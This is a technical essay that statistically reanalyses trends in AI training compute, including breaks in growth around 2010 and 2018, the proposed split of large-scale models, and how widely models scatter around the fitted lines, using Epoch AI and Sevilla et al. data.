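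A gradual rise in the growth rate that then levelled off is much harder to rule out. If the rate climbed steadily from 0.170 to 0.645 OOM a year between 2005 and 2015, the curve would match one with a sharp kink in 2010 everywhere outside those ten years. Within them, the two curves would differ by at most 0.6 OOM, much less than the 2.2 OOM spread among the models of 2010 and 2011. A gradual change also fits what is known about hardware. OpenAI reported that most of its selected results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. A kink in 2010 is a convenient approximation, but the evidence doesn't require a sudden change that year.

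### How an ignored break adds apparent volatility

The change in slope is large enough to distort measurements of scatter, whatever its exact timing. In an invented series with one model a year from 2000 to 2020, compute grows by exactly 0.170 OOM a year until 2010 and 0.645 OOM a year afterward. Every model is on the kinked trend, so the true scatter is zero.

A single regression line through all 21 models has a slope of 0.41 OOM a year, which is wrong for both decades. The first and last models are each 1.1 OOM above the line, and the 2010 model is 1.2 OOM below it. The standard deviation of the residuals is 0.72 OOM, a factor of five, and all of it comes from fitting the wrong trend. A forecaster who trusted the line would think the 2020 model used 13 times as much compute as expected, when it was exactly on the true trend.

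Real scatter around the kinked trend adds to the residuals from fitting a single line. If that scatter had a standard deviation of 1.0 OOM, the residuals from the single line would have a standard deviation of about 1.23 OOM. The change of slope has a larger effect in a series as long as the one from 1952 to 2022. With 19 evenly spaced models before 2010 and 98 after it, the change of slope alone would produce residuals with a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOM.

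Estimates of year-to-year volatility have the same problem. In the invented series, the annual change is 0.170 OOM throughout one decade and 0.645 OOM throughout the other. Subtracting the average change for the whole period leaves a standard deviation of 0.24 OOM, so K is 0.55 in natural-log units even though growth was steady within each decade. Subtracting each decade's own average gives the correct K of zero.

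To measure scatter around the trend, the simplest solution is to fit only models released since 2010, as Epoch AI does. If the faster trend began in 2012, ten of the 428 models in Epoch AI's fit belong to the earlier, slower trend. An analyst who is worried about those ten can exclude them by starting the fit in 2012.

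## Deciding whether the largest models after 2015 follow a separate trend

The break around 2010 was a change in a single trend. Sevilla and colleagues also proposed that the trend split in two in late 2015, when a group of much larger models appeared whose training compute grew at its own rate.

Residuals depend heavily on whether the models are treated as following one trend or two. GPT-3's residual is 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50) when measured from a single line through all the models from 2016 to 2022, but 0.3 orders of magnitude (a factor of about two) when measured from a separate line for the largest models.

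### The 2022 claim

Sevilla and colleagues divided the models from 2016 to early 2022 into "regular-scale" and "large-scale" groups and fitted a line to each.

| Group | Models | Start and end of fitted line (FLOP) | Doubling time | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 10^19 to 5 × 10^22 | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 10.0 | 0.33 |
| Regular-scale | 60 | 3 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^22 | 5.9 months | 4.4 to 7.9 | 0.48 |
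| Large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 | 10.7 months | 7.9 to 25.6 | 0.66 |

Training compute for regular-scale models kept growing at about its 2010 to 2016 pace, when it doubled every 5.3 months. The trend line for large-scale models begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and starts 3.1 orders of magnitude above the regular line. Because compute for the large models grew more slowly, the gap shrank to 1.5 orders of magnitude by early 2022. At those rates, the two lines would have met around 2027.

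Sevilla and colleagues proposed the split partly to explain why OpenAI had found such fast growth up to 2017. They considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or the large models had left the main trend in late 2015, in which case analyzing the two groups together would have made the split look like fast growth. They favored the second explanation, partly because training compute for regular-scale models doubled at similar rates before and after December 2017 (every 4.5 and 4.2 months).

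A slowdown can't be the whole explanation. For all models together, the doubling time was 3.7 months up to December 2017 and 4.5 months afterward, but 5.7 months over the full period. The overall trend can be slower than both parts only because the second trend line starts well below the end of the first, at 5 × 10^19 FLOP instead of 10^21. Removing the large-scale models reduces this drop from 1.3 orders of magnitude to 0.7. The reduction slightly favors treating the largest models as a separate trend, although removing the largest models from any sample would probably have a similar effect.

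Their other reason was that they thought companies had become willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends would have predicted. They cited estimated costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) warns that true costs could be several times larger or smaller than its estimates, and these figures are probably no more precise. But the three estimates fall over time, which looks more like a few exceptional projects than a new trend in budgets.

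Sevilla and colleagues themselves noted that the slower growth of the large models might be noise, and that it was hard to tell without inside knowledge whether the flagship projects were a separate category or a continuation of the old trend. In their summary of the paper, they call the division into three eras one of its "more speculative contributions".

### A threshold chosen afterward

Sevilla and colleagues picked out the large-scale models by eye, not with a statistical test, and then looked for a rule that would select them automatically. They settled on a Z-score of at least 0.76, calculated relative to models released around the same time. They had used the same comparison to remove very small models. They give the comparison window as 1.5 years in one part of the paper and two years in another.

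When Sevilla and colleagues announced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, the commenter StellaAthena objected that they hadn't meaningfully defended the split. It looked to her as if they had taken a handful of the most expensive models from each year and labeled them differently. She asked why they had left the language models Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch out of that group. Another commenter, A Ray, agreed that these four belonged with the large models, but thought the paper had done some work to distinguish the eras.

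Sevilla replied that it was reasonable to be suspicious. He described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience" and gave the threshold as 0.72. He still believed that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship models around 2016. He thought a single trend that grew quickly until 2017 and then slowed was not an entirely unreasonable interpretation, but that it explained the jumps around 2016 less well. He listed 13 models that could reasonably go in either group, including three of the four in the objection. A later version of the paper compares different thresholds.

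The table shows that comparison, which covers 83 models instead of 79. The third column is an additional calculation of how many models would exceed each threshold if Z-scores followed a single normal distribution.

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Expected from one normal population | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 18.6 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
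| 0.60 | 26 | 22.8 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 24.5 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that the threshold made little difference, which is true of the growth rates. But similar growth rates at each threshold don't show that there are two kinds of model, because any of these thresholds will separate bigger models from smaller ones.

### One group or two

In a single normal population, 22% of members are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. We would therefore expect 17.7 of the 79 models in the main analysis to be above that threshold, with a standard error of 3.7. The actual count was 19, or 24%, which is consistent with there being no separate group.

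However, two separate groups of models could produce the same count. Suppose 60 models are centered on one level of compute and 19 on a level 2 OOM higher, with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM within each group. Nearly all of the 19 will be above the threshold and nearly all of the 60 below it, so the share is again 24%. The number of "large-scale" models can be explained without a separate group, but it doesn't rule one out.

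Moving the threshold is a better test. In the invented example, a wide gap separates the groups, so lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.54 adds almost no models. In the real data, the same change adds 12 models, which makes the large-scale group 60% bigger. If all the models came from a single normal population, it would add about six. So the real models are bunched around the proposed dividing line, where two well-separated groups would have a gap.

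There are also more models with Z-scores above 0.54 than expected (32 rather than 24.5), a difference of about 1.8 standard errors. This could indicate a second group that overlaps the first, but the method also inflates some scores. A model released at the end of the data has no later models in its window, so Sevilla and colleagues compared it with models about a year older on average. Compute grows by roughly 0.6 OOM in a year, so with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOM, such a model would have a Z-score of about 0.4 even if it were exactly on the trend.

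The large gap between the two fitted lines isn't good evidence for separate groups either, because splitting a single group into high and low parts would produce a similar gap. If we cut a normal population at 0.76 standard deviations above its mean, the upper part averages 1.34 standard deviations above that mean and the lower part 0.38 below it, a difference of 1.72. The R² for all 79 models implies a scatter of about 1.5 OOM if their release dates were evenly spaced, so the cut alone would produce a gap of about 2.6 OOM, compared with an average of 2.3 OOM between the fitted lines.

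The difference in slopes is harder to explain this way. Splitting a population with constant scatter should produce two lines with the same slope, but the large-scale line rises by 0.34 OOM a year and the regular one by 0.61. The 95% intervals for the two slopes only just touch. But growth within the large-scale group slowed. Compute doubled every 3.0 months among its first seven models, up to December 2017, and every 8.7 months among the 15 that Sevilla and colleagues counted from then on. A few very large models early in the period could flatten the line for the whole group.

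The largest later models used far more compute than the large-scale trend line predicts. With a doubling time of 10.7 months, the line would have reached 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 used about 15 times as much. It would have reached 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP by July 2025, when Grok 4 used about 59 times as much. These were the largest models of their time, so we should expect them to be above the average for large models, but we shouldn't expect the gap to grow this quickly. Even at the fastest growth rate in the 95% interval, Grok 4 would have used 23 times as much compute as the line predicts.

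Better evidence for two groups would be a gap or a second peak in the residuals from a common line. But two normal groups of equal size and spread have two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart, so a real difference could easily fail to show in a histogram of 79 models. An analyst could also fit one normal distribution and a mixture of two, then compare their BICs. Evidence from outside the compute data, such as internal budgets showing that companies approved flagship projects separately from ordinary research, would help most. Sevilla and colleagues published none of these tests, and their data give little reason to prefer two groups to one wide one.

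### The running top ten and the 2018 slowdown

In 2024, Epoch AI replaced the 0.76 threshold with the running top ten. This changed the question from whether large models form a separate group to whether growth at the top changed over time. From 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 5.3x a year among the top ten, but the old definition would have given 3.7x on the same data. Epoch still uses the term "large-scale" on its database page, but for any model above 10^23 FLOP, whatever its release date.

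Epoch compared a straight-line trend with one that has a kink and one that has a jump. For each type of break, it chose the date that gave the lowest BIC, requiring at least ten models on each side. For notable models, neither break was clearly better than the straight line, with a BIC 6.2 points higher for the kink and 9.5 points higher for the jump. When Epoch resampled the data, the kink beat the straight line in 42% of samples, but the 90% interval for its date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, so the timing of any such break is very uncertain.

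The result for notable models is closer than those scores suggest. Epoch's BICs and significance tests together imply that it counted three extra parameters for a kink, but a kink adds two, a new slope and a break date. With two, the kink would be only 0.4 BIC points behind the straight line. The heavier penalty is defensible because searching through many dates makes it easier to fit noise, but the trend for notable models may still have a break.

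For frontier models, a break is clearly better than a straight line.

| Sample | Trend | BIC | Difference from straight line | Break | Growth after break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | Straight line | 239.3 | | | 5.3x a year throughout |
| | Kink | 201.4 | −37.9 | January 2018 | 3.3x |
| | Jump | 195.1 | −44.2 | June 2018 | 4.4x |
| Without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | Straight line | 222.4 | | | 5.3x a year throughout |
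| | Kink | 201.5 | −20.9 | January 2018 | 4.2x |
| | Jump | 203.2 | −19.2 | August 2018 | 4.8x |

A BIC difference of D corresponds to odds of roughly e^(D/2) to one. For a kink, the odds are more than 100 million to one with the Go systems and about 35,000 to one without them. These odds are too high because the models are not independent draws, since a model's place in the top ten depends on the models before it. Cross-validated errors, measured on models left out of the fit, also improved only slightly. But a break had the lower BIC in every bootstrap sample, with or without the Go systems. Epoch also tried every cutoff from the top five to the top 20, and a jump was preferred to a straight line each time. Those samples overlap heavily, so they are closer to one test than to 16.

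The date and size of the slowdown are much less certain. Without the Go systems, the interval for the kink runs from October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch calls it an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix.) Growth after the break could have been anywhere from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on the kind of break and the treatment of two models. Epoch puts recent frontier growth at about 4x a year but says it isn't confident in its interpretation.

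### Two earlier reports of a slowdown

Alex Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth stalled soon after OpenAI published its analysis. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he added seven newer models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest model of 2017. At the rate of growth between those two models, compute would take more than four years to double.

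Growth measured from AlphaGo Zero looks slow because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend for its time. Epoch AI gives 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP for GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016. GPT-3 used about 45 times as much, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. Comparing only two models can't show whether growth slowed or one of the models was an outlier.

Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) used more of Epoch's data, keeping only models with at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. It found that a kinked line with a slowdown fitted much better than a straight one, with a BIC difference of 32. Lohn counted a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

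Epoch AI considers this sample more sensitive to outliers than the top ten. An exceptionally large model takes up only one place in a top ten, but in a sample of record-setting models it excludes every later model that doesn't exceed it. Lohn's result supports the slowdown but doesn't independently confirm it, because both analyses used the same database and many of the same models.

Lohn also pointed to the growing intervals between OpenAI's GPT models: about 250 days from the first to the second, 500 to the third and 1,000 to the fourth. But longer intervals don't imply slower growth if compute rises by a larger factor with each model. Growth in the compute used for the largest models didn't slow further after his report. Between GPT-4 and Grok 4, it rose about 24-fold in 28 months, or 3.9x a year, close to the rate Epoch found after 2018.

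### Language models catch up

Compute growth slowed later for the largest language models than for the frontier as a whole. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 7.4x to 12.2x. A straight line fit this broad group best. For the ten largest language models, a trend with a kink in June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, fit better than a straight line, with a BIC 15 points lower. After the kink, compute grew 5.0x a year, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

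Epoch's explanation is that language models started well below the largest systems in other areas, such as games, and caught up. Developers could scale them quickly by using as much compute as others were already using. At 9.5x growth a year, against 4.2x for the frontier, language models would have gained on the frontier by a factor of about 12 in the three years to June 2020. Once they became the largest models, they defined the frontier and could no longer grow faster than it.

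Under this explanation, the 2020 break is only weak evidence about whether developers were running into new limits. But it affects forecasts for language models, because a line fitted from 2017 onward includes the years of catching up. Over three years, growth of 9.5x a year gives almost seven times as much compute as growth of 5x. Starting the fit in 2020 avoids most of this problem. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* starts there and still finds growth of 5x a year, so two and a half more years of data have not changed the estimated rate after the break.

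The exact size of the slowdown is uncertain because Epoch had only 21 compute estimates for notable language models from before June 2017. A sudden jump in compute fits the ten largest models about as well as a change in growth rate does, and it gives later growth of 6.7x a year. Epoch accepts that the evidence is consistent with growth of up to 7x a year.

### Explanations for the 2018 slowdown

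The two Go systems account for a good part of the apparent slowdown, because they raise the line just before the break and so make earlier growth look faster and later growth slower. Without them, the BIC advantage of a kink falls from 38 to 21. Among record-setting models, leaving them out removes the slowdown, with Sevilla and colleagues finding doubling times of 7.2 months for 2009 to 2016 and 7.5 months for 2016 to 2022. But those fits rest on only seven and nine models, and the interval for the earlier one runs from 3.1 to 11.9 months, so a moderate slowdown could easily go undetected. The top ten still shows a break without the Go systems, so they don't fully explain it.

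The definition of the top ten may explain much of the rest. Epoch's list has only ten models from 2010 and 2011, so most of them could enter the top ten without being unusually large. As the field grew, a model had to be further above average to qualify. If the frontier sample included nearly every listed model in 2010 but only the largest fifth by 2018, and the scatter was 1.5 OOM, the average frontier model would have moved from the middle of the distribution to 2.1 OOM above it. This would have added 0.26 OOM a year to frontier growth over those eight years. The effect would end once the sample stopped becoming more selective.

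This is about the size of the slowdown. Epoch AI estimated frontier growth of 6.9x a year from 2010 to June 2020 and 4.2x after 2018, a difference of 0.22 OOM a year. Notable models as a whole grew only 3.2x a year up to June 2020, so the gap between them and the top ten was widening, as this explanation predicts. The calculation is rough, and the largest of 100 projects does tend to be bigger than the largest of ten. But the calculation means frontier growth could have slowed even if no developer scaled up more slowly than before.

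Tracking a fixed percentile of each year's models, such as the 90th, instead of a fixed number could test whether the slowdown appears because the top ten becomes more selective as the field grows. If the slowdown disappeared, that would be the likely cause. Epoch's tests of different cutoffs don't settle this, because the top five and the top 20 also become more selective.

Epoch's tentative explanation is that developers used up spare hardware capacity. In the early 2010s, machine learning experiments were small compared with the computers researchers could have used. Once developers saw that larger models worked better, they could increase training compute quickly by adding more of the same chips. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and growth slowed.

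The history of hardware use fits a burst of growth followed by a slower pace fairly well. OpenAI reported that large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used between 0.1 and 10 petaflop/s-days, or about 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. Researchers gained little from larger runs because splitting data among more chips had diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, new training methods, specialized chips and faster connections greatly raised the limit on useful run size, at least for some applications. We would expect a burst and then a slowdown if developers quickly scaled up to the new limit.

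Very large models also brought engineering problems. Developers had to divide a model into groups of layers and train them on different chips, which often took a dedicated team. Mistakes also became more expensive. Sevilla and colleagues mention that OpenAI found an error in GPT-3's training data only after training and couldn't afford to retrain the model. Nobody has measured how much these difficulties slowed growth, and they would have existed even if the top ten had slowed for some other reason.

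The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 came too late to have started the slowdown, because Epoch's interval for the break ends in August 2019. Sevilla and colleagues suggested the shortage as one cause of slow growth among large-scale models, and GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021. The shortage could have held back some models in the 2022 paper's sample, and it overlaps with the interval for the language-model slowdown. But if it had been the main cause of that slowdown, growth should have recovered once chips became available, and it has stayed at about 5x a year.

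Budgets are a better explanation for why growth hasn't returned to its earlier rate. Lohn and Musser argued in *AI and Compute* (2022) that developers couldn't sustain that rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that spending on large training runs has grown 2.4x a year, and finds that computing performance per dollar has improved 1.49x a year since 2023. Together these give compute growth of about 3.6x a year, close to the observed rate. To keep up the earlier 6.9x at the same rate of hardware improvement, developers would have had to increase spending 4.6x a year. The cost of a single run would then have risen from $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to about $44 billion in 2026. By comparison, Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

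This doesn't show that budgets caused the break in 2018. The largest runs then cost millions of dollars, and big technology companies could have paid for much larger ones. Lohn suggested that diminishing returns made them reluctant to do so. He extrapolated from OpenAI's results on a set of programming problems and estimated that a $10 million model would solve about 64% of them, a $100 million model 74% and a trillion-dollar model 91%. But companies have since increased their spending enormously, so diminishing returns on such tests evidently didn't deter them for long.

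Training compute for the top ten models grew more slowly after about 2018, either because developers changed their behavior or because the sample became more selective. For measuring residuals, the cause matters less than the choice of trend line. A straight line fitted from 2010 would tend to be too steep for recent frontier models, and the furthest future releases would appear to fall below trend even if growth stayed steady. Growth rates of 5.3x and 4.2x a year differ by 0.10 OOM a year, so two forecasts from the same starting point would be half an OOM apart after five years. It is safer to fit only frontier models from 2018 onward, and to repeat the fit with a later starting date to see how much the residuals change.

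## Measuring how widely models scatter around the line

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis reports each fitted trend's prediction error on models left out of the fit. It doesn't report scatter directly, but scatter is the square root of the average squared error.

These errors come from ten-fold cross-validation. Epoch divided each sample into ten parts, fitted the trend to nine of them and measured the squared gap between the line and each model in the tenth. It repeated this until it had left out every part once, then averaged the results. For a straight line fitted to notable models, the average was 3.27. The square root is 1.81 in base-10 logarithms, a factor of 10^1.81, or about 64. Errors on left-out models are slightly larger than ordinary residuals, but with 333 models the difference is under 1%.

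The squared errors and their intervals in the table are Epoch's published figures, and the other columns are additional calculations. The last column divides the scatter by the slope of the same fit, using the slope after the kink for the language models.

| Sample and trend | Mean squared error (90% interval) | Scatter in OOM | Scatter as a factor | Years of trend growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models, straight line | 3.27 (2.85 to 3.66) | 1.81 (1.69 to 1.91) | 64 (49 to 82) | 2.9 |
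| Notable language models since June 2017, straight line | 2.96 (2.45 to 3.47) | 1.72 (1.57 to 1.86) | 53 (37 to 73) | 1.8 |
| Google DeepMind's running top ten, straight line | 1.37 (0.75 to 1.86) | 1.17 (0.87 to 1.36) | 15 (7 to 23) | 1.7 |
| Frontier models, straight line | 0.74 (0.47 to 0.97) | 0.86 (0.69 to 0.98) | 7.2 (4.9 to 9.7) | 1.2 |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, straight line | 0.53 (0.38 to 0.67) | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.82) | 5.3 (4.1 to 6.6) | 1.0 |
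| Running top ten language models, kink in 2020 | 0.42 (0.27 to 0.50) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.71) | 4.4 (3.3 to 5.1) | 0.9 |

For notable models, one standard deviation above or below the trend line corresponds to a factor of 64 in compute. The difference between two models released on the same day has a standard deviation √2 times as large on a log scale, or 2.6 OOM. If residuals followed a normal distribution, about one such pair in 13 would be further apart than GPT-4 and the image generator DiT-XL/2, which differ by 4.5 OOM.

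These figures measure how well a line fits models from the period it covers. The left-out models came from every part of that period, so the line was usually fitted to data from both before and after them. A forecast can use only earlier data, and its error also includes uncertainty about future growth.

### The base of the logarithms

Epoch AI's post doesn't state the base of the logarithms behind its squared errors, but the published growth rates make base 10 much more likely than natural logs. If Epoch did use natural logs, every scatter value in the table is 2.3 times too large, and the value for notable models should be 0.79 OOM.

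The standard error of a fitted slope is roughly

standard error = s / (d√n),

where s is the scatter, n is the number of models and d is the standard deviation of their release dates. The interval for notable models, 3.67x to 4.62x a year, implies a standard error of 0.030 OOM a year. With 333 models and a scatter of 1.81 OOM, d is 3.3 years. That is reasonable for a sample that covers 14 years and has more recent models than old ones. With a scatter of 0.79 OOM, d would have to be 1.4 years, so most of the models would have to come from a period of about three years.

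The language models give a sharper test because they cover a shorter period, just under seven years. Evenly spaced releases would have a d of 2.0 years. Epoch doesn't say how many language models it used, but its BIC scores contain the answer. For normally distributed errors, a straight line's score is approximately

BIC = n[ln(2π × MSE) + 1] + 2 ln n,

where MSE is the mean squared error. With 333 models and an MSE of 3.27, this gives 1,351, and Epoch reports 1,352. Solving the same equation for the other samples gives about 170 language models and 91 frontier models. With 170 language models, d is 2.0 years in base 10 and 0.9 years in natural logs.

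(If these are really 80% intervals, as Epoch's text has it, d is smaller in every case, which makes natural logs even less plausible.)

### Why the largest models scatter less

Frontier models scatter less than half as widely around the line as notable models in general. The top-ten rule would produce most of this difference by itself, because it removes the models with low compute. Developers of very large models could also be following the trend more closely.

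Suppose the residuals of notable models follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.81 OOM, and the frontier is the top 27% at any date (91 of 333 models). The cutoff is then 0.60 standard deviations above the mean. The models above it average 1.22 standard deviations above the mean, and their own standard deviation is 0.50 of the original, or 0.91 OOM. The measured scatter is 0.86 OOM. Removing the two largest residuals, to imitate leaving out the Go systems, lowers the calculated scatter to 0.80 OOM, compared with a measured 0.73 OOM. Large models may therefore be slightly more regular than the cutoff alone implies.

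The cutoff also makes the residuals lopsided. In this calculation, no frontier model can be more than 1.1 OOM below the frontier line, but there is no limit above it. A normal curve with the same standard deviation would put 11% of models below that limit and too few far above the line. In the calculation, about 5% of models are more than two standard deviations above the line, twice the share under the normal curve, and 1.2% are more than three above it, nine times the share.

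A forecast that gives the frontier trend "plus or minus 0.9 OOM" is therefore misleading even if 0.9 is the right standard deviation. In the same calculation, the middle 80% of frontier models would fall between one ninth of the trend value and 19 times it, and the median model would be at 60% of it. Percentiles of the actual residuals would be more useful than a single figure. Epoch's BIC scores also appear to assume normal errors, which is another reason not to take the odds of a break they imply literally.

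The real floor is less regular than the calculation assumes. It rises each time a new model enters the top ten, and in the early 2010s it excluded few of the listed models. But the calculation still gives a rough idea of how changing the cutoff affects the scatter. If Epoch AI's move to a top five halves the share of models that qualify, the predicted scatter falls from 0.91 to about 0.79 OOM, even with no change in how developers behave.

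The same reasoning helps explain why Google DeepMind's models have a scatter of 1.17 OOM. The sample is the organization's own running top ten, including Google Brain's earlier work, so a model can qualify with much less compute than it would need for the industry's top ten. Epoch doesn't mention excluding the Go systems from this sample, and including them would also increase the scatter.

A fixed compute cutoff, unlike one that rises with the trend, flattens the fitted line. *Historical Baseline* (2026), a preliminary refit of Epoch's data for a personal project, compared several selection rules for models released since 2018. Growth was 5.97x a year for the top ten and 6.30x for all notable models, but 2.00x for models above 10^23 FLOP. A fixed cutoff removes most models from 2020 and few from 2025, which raises the early end of the line. Residuals from that line would not measure departures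 from the actual trend.

Frontier models since 2018 are the most relevant sample for forecasting, but Epoch AI has not published a squared error for them alone. We can estimate their scatter from its study of what drives compute growth, which fitted a trend to 63 of these models. The study's 80% interval for growth, 3.74x to 4.62x a year, implies a standard error of 0.036 orders of magnitude a year. If the releases were evenly spaced over six or seven years, the scatter was 0.5 to 0.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of three to four.

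The top-ten fit in *Historical Baseline* gives a larger figure. Its R² of 0.84 implies a scatter of about 0.8 OOM if releases were evenly spaced over eight years. Epoch removed finetuned versions from its sample, but the description of how the 113 models in *Historical Baseline* were selected doesn't mention this step. *Historical Baseline* also describes itself as a first pass, so Epoch's 63 models are the better guide. A scatter of 0.5 to 0.8 OOM is reasonable for recent frontier models.

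### Outliers, breaks and domains

Two models, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, affect frontier scatter more than any choice of trend line does. Leaving them out lowers the mean squared error from 0.74 to 0.53. If the other 89 models had an average squared error of about 0.53 before the removal, these two contributed roughly 30% of the total, and each was about 3 orders of magnitude above the line. These estimates are rough because removing the two models also moves the line and lets a few other models into the top ten.

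The two systems also account for much of the width of the interval for frontier scatter. About 13% of bootstrap samples will contain neither of them. The lower end of the interval, a squared error of 0.47, is below the estimate for the sample without them.

Epoch AI described the pair as using over ten times as much compute as any earlier model, and found no later game-playing system above 10^23 FLOP. However, Epoch's list of notable models gives a much lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, at which it would not be an outlier. Leaving it out of a refit with current data could therefore have a different effect.

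Allowing a break in the trend reduces the scatter less than removing the Go systems does. For all frontier models, a kink lowers it from 0.86 to 0.79 OOM and a jump lowers it to 0.77. Without the Go systems, the scatter is 0.73 for a straight line, 0.71 for a kink and 0.73 for a jump. So even if the evidence for a slowdown around 2018 is strong, the slowdown explains very little of the distance between individual models and the line.

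Allowing a break in the trend reduces scatter somewhat more for the largest language models, whose early growth was much faster. Their scatter is 0.71 OOM around a straight line and 0.65 around a kinked one. For all notable models, neither a kink nor a jump makes a visible difference, and for Google DeepMind both increase the errors on left-out models. Epoch took this as a reason to keep the straight line for Google DeepMind, although BIC favored a jump.

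Differences between areas of research could also inflate the scatter. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends to vision, language, games and everything else from 2009 to 2022. Compute doubled every 6.0 months in vision and every 4.8 months in language, with fairly consistent growth in both. They found no consistent trend in games. The central estimate of growth there was 0.8 OOM a year, but the 95% interval ran from 0.0 to 1.1, so the data were compatible with no growth.

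They didn't publish the scatter for each area, but it can be estimated roughly from the intervals with the standard-error formula, assuming releases were evenly spaced. It comes to about 0.9 OOM for vision, 1.1 to 1.5 for language, 2 for games and 0.7 for the remaining areas. The 13 game-playing systems made up 14% of the models but would account for around 40% of the squared residuals from each area's own line.

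Sevilla and colleagues suggested that there were too few game-playing systems to show a trend, that different games are separate areas of research, or that the field hadn't pursued games as systematically as other areas. These systems also included both large corporate projects and much smaller ones. A forecaster interested in language models has little reason to keep game-playing systems in the sample.

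Language models are still hard to predict after games and other areas are removed. In Epoch's larger 2024 sample, notable language models have a scatter of 1.72 OOM, compared with 1.81 for all notable models, and their squared error is only 9% lower. Most of the variation in that sample is between large and small projects in the same area. A university group and a leading AI company can both produce a notable language model in the same month with budgets that differ by a factor of thousands.

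### Estimation error and real differences

Some of the measured scatter comes from errors in the compute estimates. If those errors are unrelated to a model's true compute, the variances add:

measured variance = real variance + error variance.

The mean squared errors in the table above are the measured variances, so we can calculate the share due to estimation error for any assumed error size. The next table gives that share for the factor-of-two errors that Sevilla and colleagues assumed and for each of Epoch's confidence grades, assuming every model in the sample has that grade.

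| Assumed error in every estimate | Error variance (OOM²) | Share for all notable models | Share for frontier models without the Go systems | Share for top language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a factor of two | 0.030 | 1% | 6% | 7% |
| "Confident" | 0.084 | 3% | 16% | 20% |
| "Likely" | 0.37 | 11% | 70% | 88% |
| "Speculative" | 0.82 | 25% | 155% | 196% |

For notable models, the calculated real scatter barely depends on how large the estimation errors are. Even if every compute estimate were "Speculative", the real scatter would be √(3.27 − 0.82), or 1.6 OOM, so most of the observed scatter comes from real differences in how much compute developers used to train the models.

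For frontier models, it is less clear how much of the scatter comes from estimation error. If the compute estimates had factor-of-two errors, the real scatter would be 0.71 OOM, compared with the measured 0.73. If they all had "Likely" errors, it would be only 0.40 OOM, a factor of 2.5. "Speculative" errors throughout would account for more than 100% of the measured variance, which is impossible if the variances add, so errors that large can't be typical of the frontier sample. If more than a quarter of the estimates had "Speculative" errors and the rest had "Confident" ones, estimation error would make up more than half of the measured variance.

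The grades may not suit this calculation well. Epoch AI gave them their current meaning only after it published the fits. For some models, the notes also give a much narrower range than the grade does. Epoch AI estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and grades the figure "Speculative", which allows a factor of 31 either way. But Epoch AI writes in its notes that the training probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of four from bottom to top. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI used Anthropic's comments about the cost to arrive at a range of about a factor of three either way.

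Errors can also make the measured scatter too small. The range for Claude Opus 4 relies on a comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose figure Epoch estimated from benchmark scores. Comparisons like this can hide a developer's unusual decisions, just as yearly hardware averages do. The measured variance leaves out the variance of such errors, so we would have to add it to find the real variance.

Compute estimates for recent frontier models probably err in both directions. Leaked or secondhand hardware details can put an estimate too far from the line, while comparisons with similar models can put it too close. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. A useful check would be to calculate scatter separately for models whose developers reported their compute and those whose compute Epoch inferred. Giving uncertain estimates less weight in the regression, which *Historical Baseline*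 lists as an open question, would reduce their influence on the line but wouldn't show whether they are too far from it or too close.

### The shape of the residuals and changes over time

To forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds, Epoch AI used residuals from a straight-line fit to notable models from 2010 to 2024. It rescaled them so that the largest training run equaled 1, and described the result as heavy-tailed, with a few models near the maximum and many far below it. On a linear scale, even a lognormal distribution with a scatter of 1.8 OOM looks like this, so the description doesn't show that the residuals themselves have unusually long tails.

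Counting the models near the top gives a partial check on whether residuals are normal. If they are, with a scatter of 1.81 OOM, a year with 24 notable models (about the average from 2010 to 2024) should have two or three within a factor of ten of the largest, including the largest itself. Epoch AI found a historical median of three a year. So a normal curve may describe the upper end of the notable sample reasonably well, though it describes the frontier sample badly.

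The growth in that number fits less well. At constant scatter, adding more models mostly pushes the largest one further out, so the number close behind it should have risen by less than 4% a year, but it rose by 11%. Developers may have been bunching together near the top, but Epoch calls the historical trend weak, and with about three models a year, a few releases could account for the faster growth.

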